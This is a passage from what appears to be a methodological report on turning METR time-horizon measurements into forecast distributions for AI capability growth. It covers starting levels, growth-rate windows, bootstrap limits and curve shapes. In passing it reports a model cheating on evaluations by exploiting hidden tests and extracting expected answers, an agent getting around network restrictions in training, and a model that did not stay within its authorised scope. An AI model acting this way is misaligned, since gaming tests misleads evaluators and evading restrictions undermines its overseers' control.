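A modeller can widen the log-normal to take in what Barry found. If the errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale. A spread of 1.5 between curves, read as a 95% range, gives a σ of 0.10 by the formula above. A reduction of anywhere between 0 and 60% corresponds to a factor between 1 and 0.4, which gives a σ of 0.23. Together with the sampling error:

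σ = √(0.37² + 0.10² + 0.23²) = 0.45

Noise in task lengths also introduces bias, because it mostly pushes the strongest models' horizons up, so the centre should move down as well. Multiplying 293 minutes by 0.7 gives a median starting level of 205 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% range of 85 to 496 minutes.

Task sampling still accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, which agrees with Barry's judgment that the task distribution is the largest source of uncertainty. The lower median adds a delay of about ten weeks. A modeller who distrusts the noise correction could weight it, for example by applying it in half of the simulated runs.

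This calculation leaves out errors that all the human times share. METR writes in its note on the limits of the time horizon that the conventions for human times could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25. Using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one would lengthen the human times by about 25%, and the best engineers would finish the tasks sooner than METR's contractors did. Which human times to use is partly a matter of definition. A simulation of research at a leading AI company needs estimates of how long the tasks would take that company's staff, and adding random noise to the contractors' times does not provide them.

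### Starting from a lower bound

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", the limit of what its task suite can reliably measure. Starting the model at 16 hours would use the lowest value the result allows. A starting interval also needs an upper end, which the suite cannot provide.

The upper end has to come from other evidence. If a modeller knows only that the horizon is at least 16 hours and draws it so that every doubling up to some arbitrary ceiling is equally likely, the ceiling determines the median. The median is 40 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours and 126 hours with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

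A better method starts with the distribution the modeller would have used before the measurement. The previous best model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours, so the modeller might use a median of 12 hours and a σ of 0.5 for Mythos Preview. These numbers are illustrative, and a modeller who expected rapid progress would choose a higher median. The simulation draws from this distribution and discards draws below 16 hours. About 28% of the draws remain, with a median of 20.5 hours, and 97.5% of those are below 41 hours.

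The cut at 16 hours is too sharp, because the measurement has its own error. A model with a true horizon of 14 hours could have done well on a lucky set of tasks and been reported as "at least 16 hours". To allow for this, the simulation keeps every draw h but gives it a weight equal to the chance that such a model would have measured above 16 hours:

w(h) = Φ(ln(h / 16) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and s is the measurement error on the logarithmic scale. With s = 0.37, a draw of 14 hours gets a weight of 0.36 and a draw of 30 hours a weight of 0.96. The median falls to between 18 and 19 hours. Statisticians treat data with a known minimum and an unknown value in the same way when they study how long patients live after a trial has ended.

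This only works if the prior distribution leaves out Mythos Preview. A modeller who has already fitted a trend that includes the model at 16 hours would count the same result twice.

A simulation that starts in late 2026 can avoid the problem by using a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, based on METR's November update. That would be a starting level of around 40 hours. The figure is third-hand and has no uncertainty interval, so a modeller should take the starting level, its uncertainty and the growth rate from the data behind Kinniment and colleagues' update.

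### Runs in which the model cheats

The scoring rule can change a horizon far more than any of the errors above. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

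METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard rule in effect assumes that Sol would have failed every time without the exploit, and counting the runs as successes assumes that it would have solved every task. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six working years, far beyond the longest task in the suite. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

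A modeller might want to treat 11.3 and 270 hours as the two ends of a range and draw between them. The result then depends heavily on how the draws are spread. A uniform distribution, which makes every hour equally likely, has a median of 141 hours. A log-uniform one, which makes every doubling equally likely, has a median of 55 hours:

√(11.3 × 270) ≈ 55

Under the growth equation, this difference shifts every milestone by about six months. The uniform distribution gives only an 11% chance that Sol's horizon is under 40 hours, while the log-uniform one gives 40%. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That favours the lower end and makes the uniform distribution a poor choice. Modellers rarely believe that every hour is equally likely when the range spans a factor of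 24, since that puts more than half of the probability in the last doubling.

Even the log-uniform draw is hard to justify when the simulation is about useful work. An employer gains nothing from a program that passes its tests because the model read the answers, so the standard rule matches the use being simulated. The interval under that rule is lopsided, so the method with two values of σ suits it, with σ at 0.42 below 11.3 hours and 0.65 above. A range between the treatments makes more sense if the question is what Sol could do in an environment without loopholes, since the first and last treatments then bracket the answer. METR's estimate was above 270 hours, though, so that figure is not a firm upper limit.

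### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions a system needs with how many people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

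The difference is in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, both features that OpenAI built for its own models. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

Even reasoning effort mattered much less than the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort.

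In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. It has an interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what customers will get.

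ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It now reports both scores with labels, but many people ignored the labels at first. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which admits it also printed this comparison, notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise is from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

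The harness seems to matter less on METR's tasks. In the January comparison of two testing frameworks on the old suite, each of the five models' horizons changed by a factor of at most about 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the switch, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR has also tried Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no significant difference. A modeller therefore cannot apply a harness correction from one benchmark to another.

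### When to mix and when to pick

A modeller can test a difference between estimates by asking whether more data of the same kind would remove it. With thousands of well-timed tasks, the success curves would nearly agree at 50%, and leaving out the public tasks would hardly matter. These differences are errors in estimating a single quantity, so the modeller should mix the estimates into one distribution. More games would not bring Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores together, because the harness is part of what each score measures. Their average, 81%, does not describe any system that has been run.

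In cases like this, the choice of score should depend on what is being simulated. A simulation of automated research inside an AI company should use the result from the harness closest to the one the company's researchers work with. A comparison of several developers' progress needs the shared harness, even if it understates them all. If a simulation covers several years and the modeller does not know which conditions will apply, running it once for each condition and reporting the results separately is clearer. If a single answer is needed, the modeller can choose a condition at random for each run, with stated weights, and keep it for the whole run. The growth rate must come from the same condition as the starting level, because combining Astra's adapter score with Sol's Standard score produces a jump that did not occur.

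### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Many simulations use the 80% horizon for the starting level, on the grounds that a system must be fairly reliable before people hand work to it. An 80% success rate on two-hour tasks can mean that the system succeeds 80% of the time on a two-hour task of average difficulty for its length (the typical reading) or on a two-hour task picked at random (the marginal reading).

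Suppose the chance of success on a task of average difficulty is 80%, which is a logit of 1.39. If half of the real tasks are two logits easier and half are two logits harder, the system succeeds on 97% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, for an average of 66%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because success on the easy ones cannot rise far above 80%. To reach 80% on random tasks, the system needs shorter tasks, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel and the two horizons are equal.

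*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong reanalysis that mainly compares growth curves, estimates both with a model that gives each task its own difficulty. It originally claimed that METR's 80% horizons follow the typical reading and overstate what AI systems can do roughly tenfold.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's figures are closer to the marginal reading. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length already makes the curve shallower. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, which the typical reading would require. Kwa compared the 80% horizons for one model, probably Opus 4.5, which were 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal) in the reanalysis and 42 minutes in METR's own results. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR's method is typical, but doubted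 that it is truly marginal, because METR does not explicitly average over the difficulties.

Barry joined the exchange and agreed that the marginal reading is the right one. His own model also uses it, but produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest recent systems. He thinks the gap comes from tasks whose length is only an expert's guess. If an expert estimates eight hours for a task that takes two, and AI systems solve it easily, the reanalysis records an eight-hour task that is unusually easy. Many such errors make difficulty look more scattered than it is, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry measures the scatter only on tasks that people have completed. The post's author accepted that this could explain the difference, and said that with the public data any estimate of the 80% horizon depends heavily on prior assumptions.

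A simulation of delegated work needs the marginal reading, because nobody knows beforehand which two-hour tasks are the easy ones. METR's figure is a reasonable centre for the starting distribution, but the spread should be wide because estimates run from about a tenth of that figure to twice it. Starting at 5 minutes instead of 42 would delay every milestone by 13 months at a growth rate of 1.93.

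The 50% and 80% horizons also need to come from the same draw. Both depend on the same two fitted numbers, and METR points out in its note on the limits of the time horizon that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Independent draws can pair a long 50% horizon with an 80% horizon that no single fit would produce, or even with an 80% horizon longer than the 50% one. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so a modeller can resample the tasks, refit the curve each time and keep the two horizons paired.

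## From a trend report to a distribution of growth rates

Unlike a starting level, a growth rate has to be estimated from several models. The modeller plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and takes its slope as g. METR publishes this result as a doubling time, which converts to g in one line of arithmetic. Redoing the fit by hand shows how many decisions went into the published number.

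### Fitting the line

Most modellers keep only the models whose measured horizon was longer than any earlier model's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4 at 101 minutes and OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, at 121 minutes, so they would exclude Opus 4. Six of the record-setting models are enough for an example.

| Model | Release | Years since GPT-4 (T) | 50% horizon in minutes (h) | ln h |
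|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 1.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.95 | 60 | 4.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.09 | 121 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.40 | 214 | 5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.70 | 320 | 5.77 |

The slope of the least-squares line is

g = Σ (T − mean T) × (ln h − mean ln h) / Σ (T − mean T)²

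with the sums running over the models. The top comes to 10.50 and the bottom to 5.68, so g is 1.85 and the doubling time is 0.693 × 365 / 1.85, or 137 days. METR fits 11 frontier models released since 2023 and gets 130.8 days, a g of 1.93.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so 107 days gives the upper end of the range for g, 2.36, and 161 days gives the lower end, 1.57. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same central value and range, so its growth-rate distribution matches METR's trend since 2023. The formula used above for starting levels turns the interval into a log-normal with a σ of 0.10. Since g is a constant divided by the doubling time, both have the same σ on the logarithmic scale, and the simulation can sample either one.

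### The choice of window

METR's table gives doubling times for three periods. For the period since 2019, METR combined old-suite estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new results. The interval shown for that period comes from the old suite, where the trend was almost identical.

| Models released since | Doubling time | 95% interval | g per year | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
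| 2019 | 196.5 days | 162 to 223 days | 1.29 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 1.93 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | none published | 2.86 | 17 times |

The doubling times for 2019 and 2024 both fall outside the interval for 2023, nearly four standard deviations from its centre. A modeller who uses the 2023 row and its interval has therefore ruled out the other two rows without arguing against them. In the earlier example, which starts from 320 minutes, the horizon reaches a working month after 2.7, 1.8 or 1.2 years, depending on the window. This spread of about 18 months is twice the spread from the 2023 interval alone. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the longest and shortest estimates differ by two and a half years.

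The windows give different doubling times because growth was uneven. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had one of about 5 minutes. At that pace, the horizon would take more than two years to double. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 93 days on average. A fit that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow stretch that a fit starting in 2023 includes.

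The case for a long window is that it averages over slow and fast periods, and a five-year simulation will probably include both. The fast period may also have had a temporary cause. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success on tasks, and a developer can multiply a small budget for it within a year, but a large budget can grow only about as fast as total spending. The post also notes that METR's original report had already described faster growth since 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but that this estimate rested on only six data points.

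The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason to distrust the 2024 window. Models crossed it between GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60, so part of the tenfold rise in those nine months may be due to METR's half-hour tasks being only slightly harder than its five-minute ones. The four 2025 models in the table above started beyond that stretch, and a line fitted to them alone gives a doubling time of 120 days, closer to the 2023 figure than to the 2024 one.

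The estimated growth rate for a year also depends on how the analyst measures it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. METR's fit to releases since 2024, on the same suite, gives 109 days, which is shorter than either yearly figure. Models released after the post account for some of the difference. The method may account for more, because a line fitted to the releases inside a window ignores how long the previous record had stood when the window opened.

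The main argument for using a short window is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are poor evidence about agents in 2026. METR left them out of its new estimates partly because they would have needed significant changes to the harness. The long trend has also underestimated recent progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied a record time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from METR's corrected 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, that trend reaches 12 hours in August 2026, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR measured at 12 hours, in February. Some of that six-month lead is noise of the kind Barry described, but probably not all of it.

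The fit alone cannot show which window to use, because analysts propose windows after seeing the data. A 2024 start attracts attention because growth since then looks fast. A modeller can give each window a weight, after first estimating the uncertainty within each one.

### What a bootstrap covers

METR's interval for the doubling time comes from the same bootstrap as its intervals for single models, so it measures how much the trend might change with a different set of similar tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* uses the same measurements but resamples the models instead, and gets a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. The two intervals have almost the same width, a σ of 0.10 or 0.11, but neither includes the error the other measures.

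If the two errors were independent, their variances would add, and σ would be about 0.15. This somewhat overstates the total, because resampling the models already captures the scatter around the trend line caused by lucky matches between a model and a few tasks. With σ at 0.15, the 95% range for the 2023 window is 98 to 175 days, which still excludes the estimates from both other windows.

All the models take the same tasks. An error common to every horizon leaves the slope alone, as noted earlier, but an error in the long tasks mostly affects the strong models, which are also the newest, and so it tilts the line. Suppose that the newer half of the models all have horizons 20% too long and that releases are evenly spread over the 2.7 years in the example. The fitted g is then too high by

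1.5 × ln(1.2) / 2.7 = 0.10

According to Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. If the interval for the trend uses the same draws, the errors for different models are independent and partly average out when the line is fitted. In the real data, though, a mislabelled long task helps every strong model at once. The bootstrap would therefore understate the error in the line's slope and overstate the error in its overall height.

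When METR changed its task suite, the growth rate g fitted to the trend since 2023 rose from 1.53 to 1.93. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but also that this interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites overlap heavily. A change this large with two-thirds of the tasks in common suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the interval implies.

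Resampling cannot reveal a bias that affects all the human completion times. One possible bias, raised by ErnestScribbler, is that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Outsiders cannot test this because METR has not published the necessary data. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their labels indicate, the newest models' measured horizons would be too short, and the true growth rate would be higher than the fitted one.

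The windows can be combined into one distribution. For example, a modeller might give the 2023 window half the weight and the other two a quarter each. For σ, the modeller could use 0.08 for the 2019 window, from its published interval, 0.15 for 2023, and a guess of 0.20 for 2024, which has fewer models and no interval. Each simulated run picks a window, draws g from it and keeps that value to the end. The median stays at about 1.93, but the 95% range widens to 1.16 to 3.69, or doubling times from 69 to 218 days. More than three-quarters of the variance (on the logarithmic scale) comes from the differences between windows, so refining the bootstrap within one window would change the result very little.

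### How record-setters bend the slope

Keeping only the record-setters is reasonable for a simulation of the frontier, but it favours models whose measurement errors were positive. Suppose four models with the same true horizon come out in one season, and each measurement has an independent error with a σ of 0.3. The highest measurement will be too high by an average of 1.03 × 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, or about 36%. The same bias in every record would raise the line without changing its slope, but the bias has probably grown, because GPT-4 had few close rivals in 2023 and several companies now release similar models within weeks of each other. A bias of this size in only the newer half of the models, as in the tilt calculation above, would make g too high by 0.17.

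This bias is smaller when models attempt the same tasks. They benefit from the same easy tasks, so their ranking is more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. A modeller can check the size of the bias by refitting the trend to the best few models of each half-year, instead of only the best one, and comparing the two slopes.

Missing measurements can distort the trend. METR's capacity is limited, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the frontier line is too low at that date. The 16-hour limit is a more systematic problem. Because of it, *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out a reported estimate of 17.4 hours, but it would have kept a model of the same true ability that measured 15 hours. Dropping the high readings and keeping the low ones flattens the end of the line. A censored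 regression, which treats the value as "at least 16 hours", avoids this in the same way as the weighting used above for the starting level.

Poleg's site, which charts METR's results file with 26 evaluated models, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days since the start of the series. Both are slightly shorter than in January, although the March 2026 correction should also have lengthened them. The correction removed a penalty that had shortened the horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, which made the trend line too steep. The models METR added after January probably made the line steeper again.

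### One dataset, many reports

Other organisations also publish doubling times, most of them close to four months. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the three estimates that follow are also based on METR's measurements. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives "roughly every four months". News coverage repeats the figure and sometimes mixes up the windows. Newsroom America, for example, attributes the four-month doubling to METR's original plot, whose doubling time was seven months.

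Counting the same data repeatedly makes a distribution too narrow. For n estimates with the same σ and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Five reports, each with a σ of 0.10, give a combined σ of 0.047 and a 95% range of about 119 to 143 days if they are treated as independent. If their correlation is 0.9, the combined σ is about 0.10, almost the same as for one report. The true correlation is hard to estimate, but it is certainly high, since the analysts use the same models, tasks and human times.

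A modeller should therefore trace each report to its underlying data and keep one estimate per dataset, preferably the one with the most recent corrections. The other reports still show how reasonable analysts differ in their choices, such as whether to use the 50% or the 80% horizon. Their estimates range from 4 to 4.5 months, which is a small difference compared with the spread between windows.

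### Evidence from other tasks

The UK institute also has a separate series based on its own cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later revised this to 4.7 months, which raises g from 1.04 to 1.77. The series draws on different tasks, so it adds information that METR's copies do not, but it covers a narrower field. Averaging it with METR's software figure would not give the growth rate of either skill, so a simulation of software research should use it as a check, and a simulation of cyber risk should use it as the main input. A modeller who had put a narrow interval around the earlier estimate would have simulated growth that was far too slow.

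Epoch's capability index covers the most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024. At the rough rate of five points per doubling given earlier, these rates imply a doubling every 122 to 130 days. The pace before April 2024 would be about 8 points a year, or a doubling every 230 days. The index's growth rate therefore also depends on the time window chosen, with a break at nearly the same date as in METR's data. Because the index includes METR's horizons, it isn't fully independent evidence.

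OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from the company's own research that don't rely on METR's tasks. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's coding agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can convert these gains to a growth rate using METR's success curve. The logit of the success rate rose by 1.05 for the shorter tasks and by 1.28 for the longer ones. If each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the logit, as in METR's data, the horizon doubled about every 4.0 months based on the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months based on the longer ones.

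The answer depends directly on the assumed value of 0.6. If a doubling added only 0.3, the horizon would have doubled twice as fast. The percentages provide a rough check, since the two groups of tasks differ by one doubling in length. Their logits were 0.69 apart in March and 0.46 apart in October, which averages close to 0.6. A bigger weakness is that the tasks were not fixed. Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures overstate growth if staff learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and understate it if staff grew more ambitious.

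| Measure | Reported growth | g per year | Rests on METR's horizons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.93 | Yes |
| Readings by the UK institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic | 4 to 4.5 months | 1.85 to 2.08 | Yes |
| Epoch's index, since 2024 | 14 to 15 points a year | 1.94 to 2.08 | Partly |
| UK institute's cyber tasks, earlier estimate | 8 months | 1.04 | No |
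| UK institute's cyber tasks, later estimate | 4.7 months | 1.77 | No |
| OpenAI's agents on research tasks, March to October 2026 | 13% to 35%, and 23% to 46% | 2.08 to 2.54 | Only for the 0.6 |

The two sources that do not use METR's tasks support a g of roughly 2 for 2026, but not the long window's 1.29 as the current rate. They provide less evidence about 2.86, which is faster than any other rate in the table but close to the rate on OpenAI's longer tasks. None of these sources indicates how long the current pace will last.

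### Release dates and what laboratories hold

The horizontal axis of a trend chart shows when the public could use a model, which may be months after the developer had it. A constant delay does no harm to the growth rate, since it moves the whole line to the right. A changing delay alters the slope. If the delay grows by r years for each year that passes in the laboratory, the public growth rate is

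g(public) = g(laboratory) / (1 + r)

If the delay grows from two months to five over one year of laboratory time, then r is 0.25, and a laboratory growth rate of 1.93 looks like 1.54 in public data.

Events in 2026 make a changing delay likely. OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

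A simulation should treat a training pause differently from a shelved release. A training pause slows the laboratory's own progress, so it belongs in the growth rate of both series. A shelved release leaves the laboratory with a capability that the public data do not show. It also leaves a gap in the list of record-setters, so the next public model will appear to make two steps at once. Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so one gap can make growth look slow for several months and fast afterwards.

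For a simulation of automated research inside a company, the relevant level and pace are the laboratory's own. With a three-month lead and a g of 1.93, the company's best internal model has a horizon 62% longer than that of the best public model. For a simulation of what customers or attackers can do with public models, the modeller should use release dates and add the delays as a separate variable instead of including them in g.

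Outsiders rarely see both series. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

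The result of multiplying g by 1.9 depends on which g the modeller picks. Multiplying 1.93 gives 3.67, or a doubling every 69 days. But METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the window since 2024 fits it best. Multiplying that window's g of 2.86 gives 5.4, or a doubling every 47 days. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae also reports that METR would not be surprised by a true ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

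OpenAI's figures are much less dramatic than Anthropic's. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. If Anthropic had been improving at Epoch's rate before its speed-up, it would now be gaining 27 to 29 points a year. Either the two companies are on very different paths, or Anthropic's earlier pace was well below the frontier's and some of its 1.9-fold speed-up is catching up. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A modeller can reasonably use them to raise the upper end of the distribution for laboratory growth, but not to multiply its centre by 1.9.

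The 228-task suite offers no reliable trend for models released after April 2026. METR last added a model to that chart in May, and a modeller who wants a growth rate for the second half of the year needs the new measurements by Kinniment and colleagues. Their suite has different tasks, so a line from the old horizons to the new ones would repeat the problem of the January update. The slope should come only from models measured on the new suite, even if that leaves few points and a wide interval.

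## Exponential, faster or levelling off: the shape of the curve

A growth rate gives the slope of the trend at one point in time. A simulation that runs for several years also needs an assumption about whether the slope will change. For distant milestones, that assumption can matter more than either the starting level or the growth rate.

### The candidate curves

Modellers usually write the curve's shape as an equation for y, the natural logarithm of the time horizon, in terms of T, the number of years since the starting date.

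| Shape | Equation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y0 + g × T | Every doubling takes the same time |
| Quadratic | y = y0 + g × T + (c / 2) × T² | The growth rate changes by c each year |
| Power law | y = a + b × (T + s)^p | Bends upwards if p is above 1, downwards if p is below 1 |
| Saturating | y = a + d / (1 + e^(−k × (T − m))) | An S-curve that levels off at a + d |
| Piecewise | y = y0 + g1 × T up to a break, then a line with slope g2 | The growth rate changes once |
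| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (s − T) | Becomes infinite at T = s |

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. The quadratic with a positive c, the power law with p above 1 and the hyperbolic curve all have this property.

The quadratic is the simplest example of how much the curve's shape matters. Starting from the earlier level of 320 minutes, with a growth rate of 1.93, it reaches a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) after the following times.

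| Yearly change in the growth rate (c) | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 0 (exponential) | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| −0.5 | 2.8 years | Never |

The curve in the last row peaks at 221 hours after 3.9 years and then falls. AI systems do not get worse as new ones come out, so a modeller who wants to simulate a slowdown should use a saturating curve or hold the horizon at its peak.

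### What the data can tell apart

The LessWrong reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026, later updated) fits four of these shapes to METR's results: exponential, quadratic, power law and saturating. METR estimates the horizons first and then fits the trend, but the reanalysis does both in one step by assuming that the AI systems' abilities follow one of the four curves over their release dates.

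All four curves fit the data almost equally well. The reanalysis scores each curve by how well it predicts each observation from all the others, and the scores differ by at most about 6 points on the new task suite and about 3 with METR's older results added. Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the mean dates at which each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. The AI Futures Project's model links the longer horizon to the full automation of coding.

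| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. These take 46 months on the exponential, or 4.3 months each, and 25 months on the quadratic, or 2.4 months each on average. The exponential reaches the first milestone 10 months after the quadratic and the second 31 months after it.

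The exponential reaches one month a year later than the late-2027 date calculated earlier for a working month, although the growth rates are nearly identical. The definition of a month may explain most of the gap, because counting 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours adds about nine months at this pace. Anyone who borrows a milestone date from another model should check its units.

The curve's shape also determines how far an error in the starting level shifts the forecast date. If the milestone is an 80% success rate on randomly chosen tasks instead of 50%, the exponential reaches one-month tasks in October 2030, a delay of 25 months. The quadratic reaches them in January 2029, a delay of 14 months, because its later doublings take less time.

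The power law can describe growth that speeds up or slows down. Its fitted exponent is above 1, so the reanalysis finds no support for growth that has been slowing all along. The saturating curve fits about as well because an S-curve also accelerates before it levels off. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimated date barely moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data provide almost no information about it.

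In a comment on the post, Thomas Kwa objected that METR's data go back to 2019 and that the saturating and quadratic curves would probably fit the early years badly. He expected an exponential or a power law bending slightly upwards to fit the whole period best. The author then refitted the curves to all the data and found a similar result, but also a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

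### Testing the curves as forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to the data up to an early date, measures their errors on later models, then adds one observation and repeats the process. It tests the curves this way because predicting a missing observation from its neighbours is easier than predicting the future. The main score is the error over the six months after each cutoff. The test covers four measures: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML.

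On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. These models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, which Epoch AI suggests is unlike the conditions developers have trained for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

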